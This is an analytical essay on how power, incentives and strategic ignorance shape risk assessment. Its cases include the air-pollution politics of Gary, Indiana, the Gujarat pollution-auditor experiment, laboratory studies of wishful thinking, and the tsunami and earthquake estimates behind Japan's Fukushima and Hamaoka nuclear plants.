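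Crenson then used interviews with political leaders in 51 cities to test whether the pattern held elsewhere. Air pollution was less likely to become an issue where industry had a reputation for power, and where industry stayed silent about pollution. Strong parties also tended to hold the issue back, since clean air gave them few favours to hand out. But where industry looked powerful, a strong party made the issue more likely to survive, because the party could use it to bargain with industry. Gary does not fit this last finding well, since it had both a powerful company and a strong party and the issue was still delayed. The company's reputation must therefore explain more of the delay than the party does.

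Keith Dowding, a political scientist who uses rational choice theory, argues instead that US Steel got what it wanted without having to act because Gary's residents were one of Olson's large, unorganised groups. He calls this systematic luck. East Chicago moved early because an official in its city attorney's office was unusually committed, and Gary followed when a persistent campaigner with a respiratory disease took up the cause. Lukes and Haglund (2005) reply in *Power and Luck* that powerful groups can create or worsen the difficulty of organising, often without meaning to. American workers struggle to form unions partly because employers face mild penalties for breaking labour law and can outlast them in a dispute. Similarly, a Gary steelworker who feared for his job would have had more to lose by campaigning than a shopkeeper in a town with five employers.

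Gary and East Chicago both had the problem of organising large numbers of people, so that problem alone can't explain the thirteen-year gap between them. The efforts of two committed individuals could, and a comparison of two towns can't rule out that kind of accident. The larger survey makes an accident less likely, though cities also inherit different agencies and habits. Szymanski compared New Jersey and Ohio, both heavily industrial and anxious to stay competitive, and traced New Jersey's stronger air pollution controls after the Second World War mainly to institutions left over from the Progressive Era, several decades earlier. Gary and East Chicago at least shared a state government, so differences between state institutions don't explain their gap.

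### Can anyone observe a non-decision?

Nelson Polsby, a defender of Dahl's approach, objected that for every event that happens, infinitely many others do not. A researcher who picks out a few of these non-events as important may be reporting only personal preferences. Polsby would count a non-event if a significant number of residents had wanted it to happen, but he thought Dahl's method would usually detect such cases anyway. Raymond Wolfinger raised a sharper objection. If a theory predicts that people will demand clean air and they don't, either somebody's power stopped them or the theory was wrong, and Wolfinger saw no way to tell which.

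Crenson compared towns so that he didn't have to imagine what people would have done without a dominant company. East Chicago showed how similar people responded to similar air pollution when no single company dominated the town. Lukes adds that hidden power may be at work even when it is hard to prove. He argues that a claim of hidden power, like any claim of influence, needs a reason to think that people would otherwise have acted differently and an explanation of how the power affected them. He thinks Crenson supplied both, because people would rather not be poisoned and US Steel's reputation for power explains why they didn't say so.

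Lukes makes the first of these conditional on clean air not putting people out of work. It was doubtful that this condition held in Gary. Greer (1974), in *Obstacles to Taming Corporate Polluters*, found that officials there feared US Steel might leave if they pressed it over water pollution. He also found that the fear had some basis, since the cost of pollution controls often helped persuade companies to close older mills. Residents who kept quiet may have made a reasonable choice to accept smoke in exchange for wages. US Steel was still the reason they faced that choice, but keeping quiet for fear of losing a job is different from not knowing that one is being harmed.

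Lukes suggests studying the third face, where nobody complains, by watching what people do when control loosens or a way out appears. In India, lower castes often adopted the customs of higher ones, and many Untouchables converted to religions that promised equality, which suggests that they had not accepted their position. On the coast, similar evidence would be villagers asking about the wall soon after the plant closed. Lukes accepts that such evidence is indirect, and a closure may change opinions for other reasons.

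### Organisations that lose sight of a danger

*Nondecisions and Power* (1975) argues that the idea of a non-decision conflates covert control by particular people with the general bias of a system. The distinction matters for technical risks because much of the work of describing them happens in offices where nobody is resisting a campaign.

The German sociologist Ulrich Beck used the phrase "organised irresponsibility" in the 1980s for a system in which each institution follows its own rules and nobody is responsible for the combined result. He described a lead-crystal factory in Bavaria that visibly showered a town with dust containing lead and arsenic. Three other glassworks nearby emitted the same pollutants, and this counted in the factory's favour in court. If a victim must prove which chimney caused which illness, every additional polluter makes the others harder to hold liable. Beck's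 idea is best at explaining why nobody pays for a response or commissions the research that would assign blame. This can happen without anyone intending it, although firms that benefit from a strict rule of proof may defend it deliberately. As a general theory, the idea is hard to refute, because almost any unsolved problem involves several institutions. Researchers could test it more fairly by checking whether dangers get more attention after a legislature makes all the polluters in an area jointly liable.

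Other organisations accept that a danger exists and write a plan for it that could not work. In *Mission Improbable*, Clarke calls such plans "fantasy documents". They reassure the public and the organisation itself that somebody is in control. His cases include the oil industry's plans for spills in Prince William Sound, Alaska, where the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in March 1989 and spilled roughly 250,000 barrels of oil. State officials could tell on the first day that Alyeska, which ran the pipeline and its tanker terminal, was not carrying out the approved plan.

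According to a defence of the plan in an Alaska Legislature committee file, everyone who reviewed the plan knew that even a spill of about 4,000 barrels would put oil on the shore, in the best conditions and with every cleanup method available. The real spill was about sixty times larger. The reviewers, who included the federal Bureau of Land Management, approved the plan anyway, as the terms of the pipeline's right-of-way required. If this account is accurate, the plan met the formal requirements even though its reviewers knew its limits, which is arguably worse than if they had been misled.

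Clarke's concept of fantasy documents explains how a ministry can list a danger, write a scenario for it and still have no workable response. The planners need not intend to deceive anyone, since a rule may require them to write a plan even when no good one is possible. After BP's 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, Grist's *Disaster contingency plans are ‘fantasy documents’* reported that Clarke would apply the term to most corporate contingency plans. That may be too broad, because plans that work attract much less study.

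Lynn Eden's *Whole World on Fire* (2004) explains an omission that has even less to do with profit. For decades, American planners calculated the damage from nuclear weapons by blast alone, although large weapons would also start mass fires that could destroy buildings well beyond the reach of the blast. Eden traces the omission to the Second World War, when the Air Force thought of bombing as the precise destruction of specific targets with explosives. After the war it hired structural engineers, who worked out how much pressure each type of building could withstand and put the results into planners' tables. Fire specialists had advised on incendiary bombing during the war, but nobody built up their knowledge in the same way. Planners came to regard fire damage as too unpredictable to calculate, largely because their organisation had never funded work on how to predict it.

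Eden's account covers both the severity of a scenario and the research behind it, and it doesn't require anyone to have wanted fire left out. Leaving it out could still serve an interest, because planners who underestimate what each bomb destroys appear to need more bombs, which suits a service that wants a larger arsenal. Eden preferred to explain the omission by routine, and the wartime history supports her, since the habit of thinking in terms of blast was older than the nuclear arsenal, but an interest may still help preserve an omission it didn't create.

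*Undone Science* (2010), by Scott Frickel and colleagues, examines research that campaigners or citizens' groups want but nobody funds or finishes. In one case, people living beside refineries and chemical plants in Louisiana collected air in plastic buckets when the smell was worst. Regulators could set the results aside because the samples covered only a few minutes, while official standards used averages over much longer periods. Something similar happened in Gary in 1971, when the city's health commissioner, Herschel Bornstein, asked the state's pollution board to test water from the river beside the steel mill. The board refused because it tested only drinking water for local health departments. Greer notes that one of the key officials involved soon left to run environmental control at another steel company. The drinking-water rule may have been an ordinary routine, a convenient excuse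 or both. The idea of undone science explains why research is missing and, as a result, why estimates of likelihood are shaky. It also partly answers Polsby, because real people have asked for the studies that don't exist.

### Suppression or inattention

A gap in a risk register can result from suppression or inattention. If the gap would still be there with a weak owner, the cause is inattention. Suppression sometimes leaves a trace, such as a deleted paragraph or a cancelled survey, and Bachrach and Baratz thought that investigators could infer intentions from conduct, as courts do. The kind of power that Crenson described leaves fewer traces, because people who expect to lose don't write the draft. A lack of records is therefore weak evidence for or against suppression.

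A more revealing test is to see what happens when a credible person points out the danger. Someone who had merely overlooked it should respond. By Eden's account, government-funded physicists eventually developed ways to predict fire damage, and planners still left it out. Forgetfulness alone cannot explain that, but entrenched routine or a preference for the old answer can. To tell which, a historian would need to know whether the same planners also resisted changes that would have made each weapon look weaker. If they resisted equally in both directions, routine is the better explanation.

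Greer's study of Gary comes close to a natural experiment of this kind. Richard Hatcher, elected mayor in 1967, was the first local politician to raise water pollution. He had promised a law against it, but then did nothing. Greer's reasons are that Hatcher lacked a council majority and did not control the health board, his aides gave the matter low priority, residents weren't pressing for action, and officials knew little about the river and were afraid of provoking US Steel. Some of these obstacles later went away. Hatcher gained a council majority and appointed Bornstein as health commissioner. Bornstein entered the steelworks with a search warrant, took his own samples and had a private laboratory analyse them. The city still passed no law, and Bornstein resigned, partly because he felt that City Hall did not support him. The remaining explanations are low priority, weak local pressure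 and fear of the company, since ignorance and a hostile council were evidently not the main obstacles.

Gary made serious efforts to control smoke from the same mill under the same mayor, so fear alone doesn't explain why the city treated water pollution differently. The smoke fell on Gary itself, but the mill's waste drifted away from the city's water intake, three miles out in Lake Michigan, and reached Chicago's water system three or four days later. The people with the most reason to complain about the waste therefore couldn't vote in Gary.

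## Experiments on incentives, power and the judgement of risk

Crenson had to compare Gary with a city that differed from it in several ways. Experimenters avoid this problem by assigning people or firms to conditions at random, so that the groups differ only by chance and in the condition they were assigned. The results in one group then show what would have happened to the other under a different condition. Many experiments on interests and judgement use students or online volunteers, but one of the most useful took place in several hundred Indian factories.

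### Who pays the auditor

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 the state's High Court had required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Auditors visited three times a year, measured the pollution in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sent their findings to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing the customer.

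Under the system's rules, audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and an auditor who filed a false report could lose the right to work. Even so, the plants, the auditors and the regulator all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. Some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements they reported.

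The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. A random draw put 233 of them under new rules and left 240 under the old ones. Under the new rules, the researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice. A central fund paid the auditor 45,000 rupees regardless of the findings. Engineers from independent colleges then visited unannounced and repeated a random fifth of the measurements, typically within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the fee depended on how closely the auditor's figures matched the engineers' figures. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

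Near the end of the second year, the engineers also visited a sample of plants under the old rules without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit for particulates, the soot and dust from boiler chimneys, and that 73% were between three-quarters of the limit and the full limit. The engineers found 19% in that range and 59% over the limit.

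Reported emissions can cluster just below a limit for an innocent reason, because a plant that wants to save money will clean up only as much as the law requires. They could also cluster there because a captured regulator had set the limit at a level the plants could just meet. In either case the true emissions would also have clustered just below the limit, but they did not.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut these false reports by about 80%. Some auditing firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come from more honest firms joining the scheme. This finding also weakens a claim by the psychologist Max Bazerman and his colleagues that auditors who are deeply involved with a client find it psychologically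 impossible to stay impartial. The reform did not end false reporting, though. Auditors under the new rules still put 39% of particulate readings in the narrow band, where the engineers found only 14%.

The plants under the new rules then polluted less. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found their average pollution 0.21 standard deviations lower (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the fall was in water pollution, and nearly all of it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern, because a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10% of cases when a reading was up to one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70% when it was over ten times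 the limit.

The size of the fall is less certain than its direction, because a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for much of it. Capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves the estimate. The researchers had reason to think those readings were real, because the same plants had long records of violations. They also estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300, but called these figures far from definitive.

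Every plant under the new rules received the whole package, so the experiment cannot show which part mattered most. The sample was too small to test each part separately, and some parts would probably fail alone. If auditors earned more but nobody checked their work, they could keep the extra money or pass it back to the plant. If engineers checked the work but plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would win customers. Accuracy pay began a year after the rest, which provides some separate evidence of its effect. Just as it started, reported pollution at the plants under the new rules jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation. But this compares one year with another, so anything else that changed for those plants at the same time could have contributed.

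At the imaginary coastal plant, the owner would choose and pay the consultant who models the tsunami. The Gujarat results give good reason to expect the consultant to estimate a wave just below the height that would require a new wall. They are weaker evidence that paying the consultant from public funds would fix this, because nobody in Gujarat tested that change alone. The estimate would also be harder to check, because nobody can remeasure a rare wave as the engineers remeasured the chimneys. Any bonus for accuracy would have to depend on work that a second team could repeat, such as surveying the sand or mapping the sea floor.

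### Choosing not to know

The Gujarat auditors either knew the true figures or had not bothered to find them. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, studied how people behave when they can avoid finding out whether they are harming someone. In the basic version of their game, one person chose either $6 for themselves and $1 for a stranger, or $5 for each of them. About 74% chose the equal split.

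In the second version, the choosers still knew that A paid them $6 and B paid them $5, but they did not know what the stranger would get. The stranger's payments were equally likely to be the same as before or swapped, which would make A better for both people. Choosers could find out for free by clicking a button, but about 44% never did. When the two people's interests conflicted, only 37% of choosers picked the generous option, half the share in the basic version.

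For someone who doesn't click, either option gives the stranger $3 on average, so taking the extra dollar looks harmless. Clicking has a 50% chance of revealing that the extra dollar would cost the stranger $4. In the basic version, where people knew the payoffs, only 26% took the extra dollar, so some of the 44% who stayed ignorant would probably have turned it down if they had known. Dana, Weber and Kuang concluded that many people are fair mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to themselves or to others.

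People might also leave the button unclicked because clicking takes a little effort and delays the payment, or because they tend to judge a harmful omission less severely than a harmful act. To address these explanations, Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also titled *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, replaced the button with two folders, one that revealed the stranger's payments and one that hid them. Everyone had to open one, and even the experimenters could not tell who had done what. About 53% still opened the folder that hid the payments, and the share who chose generously fell from 78% to 22%. Only 27 students made decisions, spread over three situations, so this replication is weak evidence on its own.

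*Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combined the results for 6,531 participants and found that 40% avoided information about how their choices affected others. Generous choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could avoid this information than when they received it automatically. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) looked at 14 studies that used the original game or close variants. In the median study, 44% avoided the information, the same as in the first experiment, but the rate ranged from 16% to 73%, and researchers can explain only part of this variation.

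The best understood influences on whether people look at the information are cost and having an excuse not to look. People look more often when looking or being fair costs them less, and less often under time pressure. The default also matters a great deal. In a 2014 experiment by Grossman, ignorance was most common when people stayed ignorant unless they acted, less common when they had to choose either way, and least common when they saw the information unless they declined it. Other influences are harder to explain. Putting the decision to look on a separate screen greatly reduced ignorance in one study but made almost no difference in another. Some experiments in Norway, and some involving donations or trust, found no effect of this kind.

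Some people avoid looking so that they have an excuse for a selfish choice, but others are inattentive or don't think ahead. A gap in a risk register is hard to interpret for the same reason, since it could be deliberate or an oversight. Experimenters can separate the two causes better than historians can. When they changed the game so that ignorance no longer excused a selfish choice, people readily clicked the button to look, which they would not have done if they were simply lazy.

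These games add another motive for strategic ignorance. The coastal plant's owner feared an order to build the wall, but nobody could order the choosers in the laboratory to do anything, and many still preferred not to know. An owner might avoid the survey even if the law imposed no duty to act on it, because it is more comfortable to leave a wall at six metres without having seen the sand. Outsiders may encourage this by blaming the owner less. Grossman and Hua cite work by Bartling, Engl and Weber in which ignorance still gave people some protection from blame.

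The finding about defaults would be the easiest for a regulator to use. If surveys happen only when an owner commissions one, the owner can avoid the evidence by doing nothing. If a geologist visits every ten years unless the owner applies to stop the visit, avoiding the evidence requires a signed request. The experiments suggest that fewer people would make that request, but the participants were giving up only a dollar, while an owner could be giving up $200 million.

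### Seeing what one hopes to see

People may also look at the evidence and misread it. Before 2024, laboratory studies had found only patchy support for wishful thinking about the future. Alexander Coutts, for example, found it in one of three tasks. In *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (2024), Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues suspected that the results were patchy because the experiments mostly offered prizes, whereas real denial usually concerns something people dread.

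In one experiment, 60 people in Amsterdam watched a striped pattern flash on a screen for 150 milliseconds and reported whether it tilted left or right. In each block of trials, one direction carried a threat. If the pattern tilted that way, the participant had a one-in-three chance of a mild electric shock within the next eight seconds. Answers did not affect the chance of a shock, and correct ones could win money, so participants did best by reporting what they saw. They were right 72.3% of the time when the pattern was harmless and 68.6% when it was threatening. The researchers kept switching which direction carried the threat, so a habit of answering "left" could not have produced the gap.

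Three larger online experiments threatened participants with losing some of their money instead of a shock. The threat lowered accuracy by about 17 percentage points when people judged the same striped pattern, 4 when they combined eight patterns, and 8 when they judged whether a screen held more red dots or blue ones. Across all 1,114 people in the four experiments, accuracy averaged 78.1% for harmless patterns and 69.8% for threatening ones. Guessing would give 50%, so the threat removed almost a third of the participants' advantage over chance.

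Engelmann and colleagues had worked out in advance what a person would do who balances the comfort of a hopeful belief against its costs, much as Bénabou's employees do. If W is the amount of wishful thinking, their formula is

W = 2σqZ / (M + 2λ).

σ is how strongly the person feels dread, q is the chance that a threatening pattern brings the bad outcome, and Z is how bad that outcome is. M is the prize for accuracy, and λ is how hard it is to believe something against the evidence, which is higher when the evidence is clear. The formula predicts more wishful thinking when the evidence is ambiguous or the threat is larger, and less when the prize is larger.

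The prediction about ambiguity held in all four experiments. With the threat of shocks, for example, the gap was about 8 points for the hardest patterns and 2.4 for the easiest. The predictions about money were less accurate. Raising the prize for a correct answer from £0.10 to £8 left the gap at about 17 points. Raising the possible loss from £0.10 to £5 made people more anxious but widened the gap by only 2.7 points, which could easily be chance. Taken literally, the formula implies that a loss fifty times larger should increase wishful thinking far more. People seem to respond much more to whether there is a threat than to its size.

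Higher prizes did help in one situation, the dot task, where participants had up to 40 seconds and could count the dots. Some worked harder for the larger prize, became more accurate, and showed less wishful thinking. Extra effort made no difference when a pattern vanished in a fraction of a second. This fits the Gujarat results, where auditors with a reason to be accurate could take a proper sample. Paying a tsunami expert for accuracy should therefore help if the expert can dig another trench, but much less if the expert can only re-examine the same ambiguous layer of sand.

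A fifth experiment, with 600 people, presented the same kind of money either as a possible loss or as a possible gain. Participants showed wishful thinking only when facing losses, and were slightly too pessimistic about gains. The result supports the explanation for the earlier mixed findings and suggests that dread drives the effect more than hope does.

### Taking a side and being in charge

Merely having a side in a dispute can distort how a person reads evidence, as dread can. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997), by the economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein, describes experiments in which pairs of participants read the file of a real Texas lawsuit. An injured motorcyclist had sued a driver for $100,000. One person in each pair represented the motorcyclist and the other the driver. Before negotiating a settlement, each privately guessed what a judge had awarded, with a small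 bonus for a close guess. Those representing the motorcyclist guessed about $14,500 more on average than those representing the driver, although both had read the same file.

When participants knew their side before they read the file, 28% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% when they learned it afterwards. The bias apparently enters while people are reading and deciding which facts are important, and it is weaker if they have already formed a view. An engineer who knows that the owner wants a low wave estimate may sincerely find the evidence for a low wave more convincing, and a campaigner's geologist may do the same with the evidence for a high one. A regulator could ask both to assess the sand before they learn which coast it came from, though that would be impractical where only one coast has a nuclear plant.

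Holding power may change how people judge danger even when they have no side to defend. In *Power, Optimism, and Risk-Taking*, Anderson and Galinsky (2006) reported five studies in which people who felt powerful, or had been prompted to, were more optimistic about risks and more willing to take them. If the same were true of executives, those with the most authority over a dangerous plant would also be the least inclined to worry about it, whatever they stood to gain.

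Of the laboratory findings, Anderson and Galinsky's is the weakest for judging institutions. Part of the evidence is a correlation, and people who are optimistic by temperament may feel powerful for that reason. The rest relies on brief prompts, a method whose results have often failed to replicate in social psychology. In a related study in 2010, Carney, Cuddy and Yap reported, from 42 participants, that briefly holding an expansive posture made people more willing to gamble. Ranehill and colleagues repeated the test in 2015 with about 200 people. Those who held the expansive posture said they felt more powerful but took no more risks than the others. This result concerns posture, so it doesn't refute Anderson and Galinsky, but it shows that people can feel more powerful without taking more risks. Real authority also brings staff, information and blame, which a short laboratory exercise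 can't reproduce.

### From volunteers to institutions

The largest prize for accuracy in the wishful-thinking experiments was €20, and the choosers in the first ignorance experiment gave up a dollar at most. The experiments give only limited support for the idea that people would be more careful with billions at stake, since making the prize much larger usually failed to reduce wishful thinking, and some people chose ignorance even when it cost them money. But a prize of £10 is still small, and no participant faced prison or the loss of a career.

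The short time horizons are a more serious difference. Engelmann's participants dreaded something that would happen within eight seconds or not at all. A manager whose plant may flood within the next forty years, perhaps after the manager has retired, may feel no dread and so have no motive to deny the risk. Shavell's model of calm neglect would then explain the manager's inaction better than wishful thinking does.

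Organisations can also correct or strengthen an individual's error. In a company, colleagues may object, and there are written procedures and sometimes an outside reviewer. But *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* argues that people can keep a biased belief much more easily when all their peers share it. Promotion may also matter. In the online experiments with monetary losses, people who engaged in wishful thinking in one half of the trials tended to do so in the other half (a correlation of about 0.5). If a firm promotes its most reassuring managers, its leaders could be considerably more prone to wishful thinking than a random group of volunteers. They could be less prone to it if the firm promotes cautious managers.

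None of these experiments assigned control of a dangerous technology at random, and no government is likely to do so. The Gujarat experiment changed the auditors' incentives but not who owned the factories. Researchers could get closer to the question by studying existing hazards. A country with several hundred privately owned dams could assign flood consultants at random to half of them, pay those consultants from a common fund, and let the other owners hire their own. If the owners' consultants predicted smaller floods on similar rivers, the reports would show the difference long before any of the dams faced its worst flood.

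## Accident inquiries: how nuclear operators set the earthquakes and tsunamis they planned for

Two Japanese power companies have had to disclose their records on the earthquakes and tsunamis that their nuclear plants had to be able to withstand, one after a disaster and the other after a tip-off. In both cases, the company that would have paid for stronger defences also produced the estimates that the regulator relied on.

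### Fukushima: a forecast and a request for more study

Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) built the Fukushima Daiichi plant on a coastal bluff about 35 metres high, which it cut down to 10 metres for the first four reactors. The original design assumed a tsunami of 3.1 metres, based on one that crossed the Pacific from Chile in 1960. In early 2002 TEPCO raised the figure to 5.7 metres, using a new method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers that was based on research power companies had paid for.

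In July 2002 the government's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion published a forecast for the Japan Trench, which runs along the Pacific coast. The trench had produced three great tsunami earthquakes in 400 years, none of them known to have struck off Fukushima. The experts concluded that another, of about magnitude 8.2, could happen anywhere along it. They put the chance over thirty years at about 20% for the whole trench and about 6% for any one stretch, or roughly once in 500 years per stretch. That August the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, then the nuclear regulator, asked TEPCO to calculate the wave such an earthquake would cause off Fukushima. According to an internal email later disclosed in court, TEPCO's staff resisted for about forty minutes, and the agency dropped the request.

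In 2008 TEPCO calculated how high a tsunami could reach at its Fukushima plant, because new guidelines required every operator to recheck its plants. A subsidiary took a model of the 1896 earthquake, which had struck further north, and moved it to the sea off Fukushima. The simulated wave reached 15.7 metres at the southern end of the site, almost six metres above the ground on which the reactors stood. In June the engineers showed the result to Sakae Muto, then deputy head of the nuclear division. A sea wall would have cost tens of billions of yen (hundreds of millions of dollars) and taken about four years to build.

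On 31 July Muto decided to ask the Society of Civil Engineers which earthquakes operators should plan for, and to keep using the existing method until the society answered. TEPCO gave the regulator the 15.7-metre figure on 7 March 2011. Four days later a magnitude 9.0 earthquake sent a tsunami over the site. The water around the first four reactors reached about 11.5 to 15.5 metres above sea level and flooded the emergency power supplies, and three reactors melted down.

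The owner of the imaginary coastal plant gained by refusing a survey. TEPCO paid for a study, which had the same practical effect because nobody would build a wall until it ended. One way to judge such a request is to ask whether the company would have wanted more research if the estimate had been low. TEPCO adopted the 5.7-metre figure within weeks of the method's publication. That looks like a double standard, though planning for 5.7 metres required only minor work on some pumps, and any organisation reasonably wants better evidence before spending a hundred times as much.

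### What the inquiries concluded

Japan's parliament, the Diet, set up its own commission under the physician Kiyoshi Kurokawa and gave it legal power to demand documents. The commission, known as NAIIC, interviewed 1,167 people and concluded in 2012 that the accident was man-made. It found that the regulator and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami higher than the site could cut off all electricity. It also described the regulators as captives of the industry, which knew far more about the plants than they did.

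NAIIC's best evidence for this concerned a total loss of power, which can stop the pumps that cool a reactor. A 1990 guideline from the Nuclear Safety Commission told designers that they need not consider a long power cut, because somebody would soon repair the lines or start a backup generator. A few years later, a working group of the Commission reviewed the rule and asked the power companies for reasons to keep it, and the rule stayed in place. NAIIC had to use its legal powers to get the papers that proved this, after officials failed to answer several requests.

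This episode comes close to meeting all three requirements for showing influence. The companies had an interest in avoiding the expense, and the request for reasons gave them a channel for influence. American regulators provide a comparison, since they had adopted a rule on total power loss in 1988. But that rule generally required plants to cope for only hours, and Fukushima was without power for more than a week. The same rule in Japan would probably have delayed the meltdowns rather than prevented them.

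The government's own inquiry, led by the engineer Yotaro Hatamura, chose not to assign personal blame, hoping witnesses would speak more freely. It also criticised TEPCO's preparations, but put more weight on a shared belief that such an accident would not happen. Muto and Masao Yoshida, the manager who oversaw the department in 2008, had regarded the 15.7-metre wave as hypothetical. Yoshida became the plant's manager in 2010 and was there when the tsunami came. Like the mortgage managers who bought houses at the peak of the American housing bubble, he apparently didn't act as if he privately expected a disaster, although he had less choice about a company posting than they had about buying a house.

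TEPCO argued in its 2012 report that the forecast was immature. The forecasters had not specified an earthquake source off Fukushima that engineers could use, and in 2003 they had graded their confidence in the location and probability at C, on a scale from A to D. The Central Disaster Management Council, which plans for earthquakes nationally, left the Fukushima scenario out of its work in 2006. The council did not operate reactors, so its choice is evidence that doubts about the forecast were sincere. But the government also had a financial reason to leave the scenario out, because planning for a larger tsunami would mean paying for larger defences.

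A few months later TEPCO changed its position. In October 2012 an internal reform group concluded that the company could have prepared better, and that staff had feared that admitting a need for stronger safety measures would lead to public alarm, lawsuits and pressure to shut the plants until the work was finished. TEPCO was describing its own strategic ignorance. But by then the state had taken control of the company, which hoped to restart another plant and had good reason to sound contrite.

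### What the courts decided

Prosecutors declined to charge TEPCO's executives, but a panel of citizens forced a trial. In 2019 the Tokyo District Court acquitted the former chairman Tsunehisa Katsumata, the former vice-president Ichiro Takekuro, and Muto, and the High Court agreed in 2023. Katsumata died in 2024, and the Supreme Court upheld the other two acquittals in March 2025. The judges did not think the 2002 forecast was reliable enough to create a criminal duty to shut down the plant.

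Shareholders had more success at first. In 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four former executives to pay the company about 13.3 trillion yen, then about $97 billion. It found Muto's delay unreasonable and thought watertight doors and similar measures, installed while the study went on, could have prevented the disaster. The Tokyo High Court overturned the order in June 2025, again because it did not consider the forecast strong enough. Even if the order had stood, the four men could have paid only a tiny fraction of it, an extreme case of the problem Shavell described.

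In June 2022 the Supreme Court voted three to one to reject claims against the state for failing to regulate TEPCO. The majority reasoned that a wall designed for the 2008 estimate would probably not have stopped the actual tsunami, because the earthquake was far larger than forecast and much of the water came from a different direction. The dissenting judge thought the regulator should also have required watertight buildings.

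None of these rulings settles whether TEPCO's interests influenced its estimate. An executive can be innocent of a crime and still have given a forecast less weight because acting on it would be expensive. But in the shareholders' case, two panels of judges with no stake in the plant interpreted much the same evidence in opposite ways, so engineers inside TEPCO could have honestly disagreed about it too.

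### Hamaoka: choosing the earthquake

Hamaoka, the plant with the 18-metre embankment in the IAEA's training slides, leaves much less room for honest disagreement. It stands where seismologists expect a great earthquake from the Nankai Trough. Its owner, Chubu Electric, shut it down in 2011 at the government's request. After Fukushima, Japan replaced its nuclear regulator with the Nuclear Regulation Authority and tightened the rules. When Chubu applied in 2014 and 2015 to restart two of the reactors, it had to calculate the strongest shaking they would need to withstand.

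One way to do this is to simulate the rupture of a fault on a computer. Random numbers fill in details that nobody can know, such as exactly how the break spreads, so each run produces a somewhat different seismic wave. Chubu Electric had told the regulator that it would produce 20 waves for each case, average them and use the wave nearest the average, according to its later *Report on Inappropriate Conduct in Setting the Design-Basis Ground Motion at Hamaoka* (2026). The comparison covered how strongly each wave would shake structures that sway at different speeds, in three directions. The wave nearest the average should be typical, so luck has little effect on the result.

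From 2012 at the latest, the company's engineers instead had a contractor produce many sets of 20 waves, for example by combining ten versions of one random element with ten of another to make 100 sets. Each set had its own wave nearest that set's average. The engineers picked the set they preferred, and the regulator saw only that set.

In 2018 they began a cruder practice. The regulator had told Chubu that May to plan for an earthquake on A-17, a fault close to the plant, and to assume that the rupture could begin nearer the surface than the 8 kilometres the company had used. Chubu chose 5 kilometres. After the engineers confirmed that none of their sets gave a suitable wave, they put every individual wave into a spreadsheet (2,000 waves for 100 sets) and kept those that fitted under a design limit the company had already drawn up. They chose one they liked from these, then picked 19 others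 so that the chosen wave would be nearest the average. For some larger earthquakes, they also checked the wave with the staff who designed the buildings and equipment before settling on it.

In March 2026 the company had documents showing the first practice in 105 of its 225 cases and the second in three, although employees recalled using the second in 80. It could not yet classify another 77. In September a panel of outside lawyers found false explanations, concealment or other improper conduct in at least 208 of the 225 cases, according to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026). The panel had too little material to decide on the remaining 17.

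### How far repetition can move an estimate

Some invented figures show how much the first practice can achieve. Engineers measure the strength of shaking in gal, and about 980 gal equals the acceleration of gravity. Suppose that a set's representative wave averages 1,000 gal, and that chance moves it up or down with a standard deviation of 50. If the results follow a bell curve, the lowest of n sets should on average be

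1,000 − 50k,

where k depends on n and is about 1.5 for 10 sets, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000. The lowest of 100 sets is therefore likely to be near 875 gal. An honest company that produced a single set would get a figure that low only about once in 160 attempts.

All 100 sets would follow the promised rule, so a reviewer who checked the chosen one would find no error. The propagandist in Weatherall and colleagues' model has the same advantage, since every result that reaches the policymakers is genuine. The reviewer could detect the selection only by learning how many sets the company threw away.

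Repetition works less well the further the result of an honest calculation is from the one the company wants. Suppose the company wants a representative wave below 1,200 gal. If honestly generated sets produce representative waves that average 1,300, the chance that at least one of 100 falls below the limit is about 90%. If a closer or shallower fault raises the average to 1,400, that chance drops to about 0.3%. But individual waves vary much more than representative ones. If their standard deviation is 150, about 180 of the 2,000 waves would still fall below 1,200 with the higher average, and the company could pick one of those and build a set around it. This is presumably why the engineers turned to the second practice just after the regulator made the assumptions about A-17 harsher.

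The Authority broadly approved Chubu's figures in September 2023. Slides by Chubu Electric (2024), *On the Design-Basis Ground Motion at Hamaoka*, give the main figure for the older part of the site, including both reactors, as 1,200 gal. Chubu calculated that figure with a separate formula based on an earthquake's size and distance, while the strongest of the approved fault simulations reached 1,173 gal. Kamisawa (2026), in *Origin and Motivation of Data Fabrication of Design Basis Seismic Ground Motion*, an article for an anti-nuclear citizens' group, guesses that the engineers wanted to keep the simulations from greatly exceeding 1,200. The company's description of its spreadsheet supports the guess, because it shows that the engineers kept only waves that fitted under, or close to, a limit drawn with that formula.

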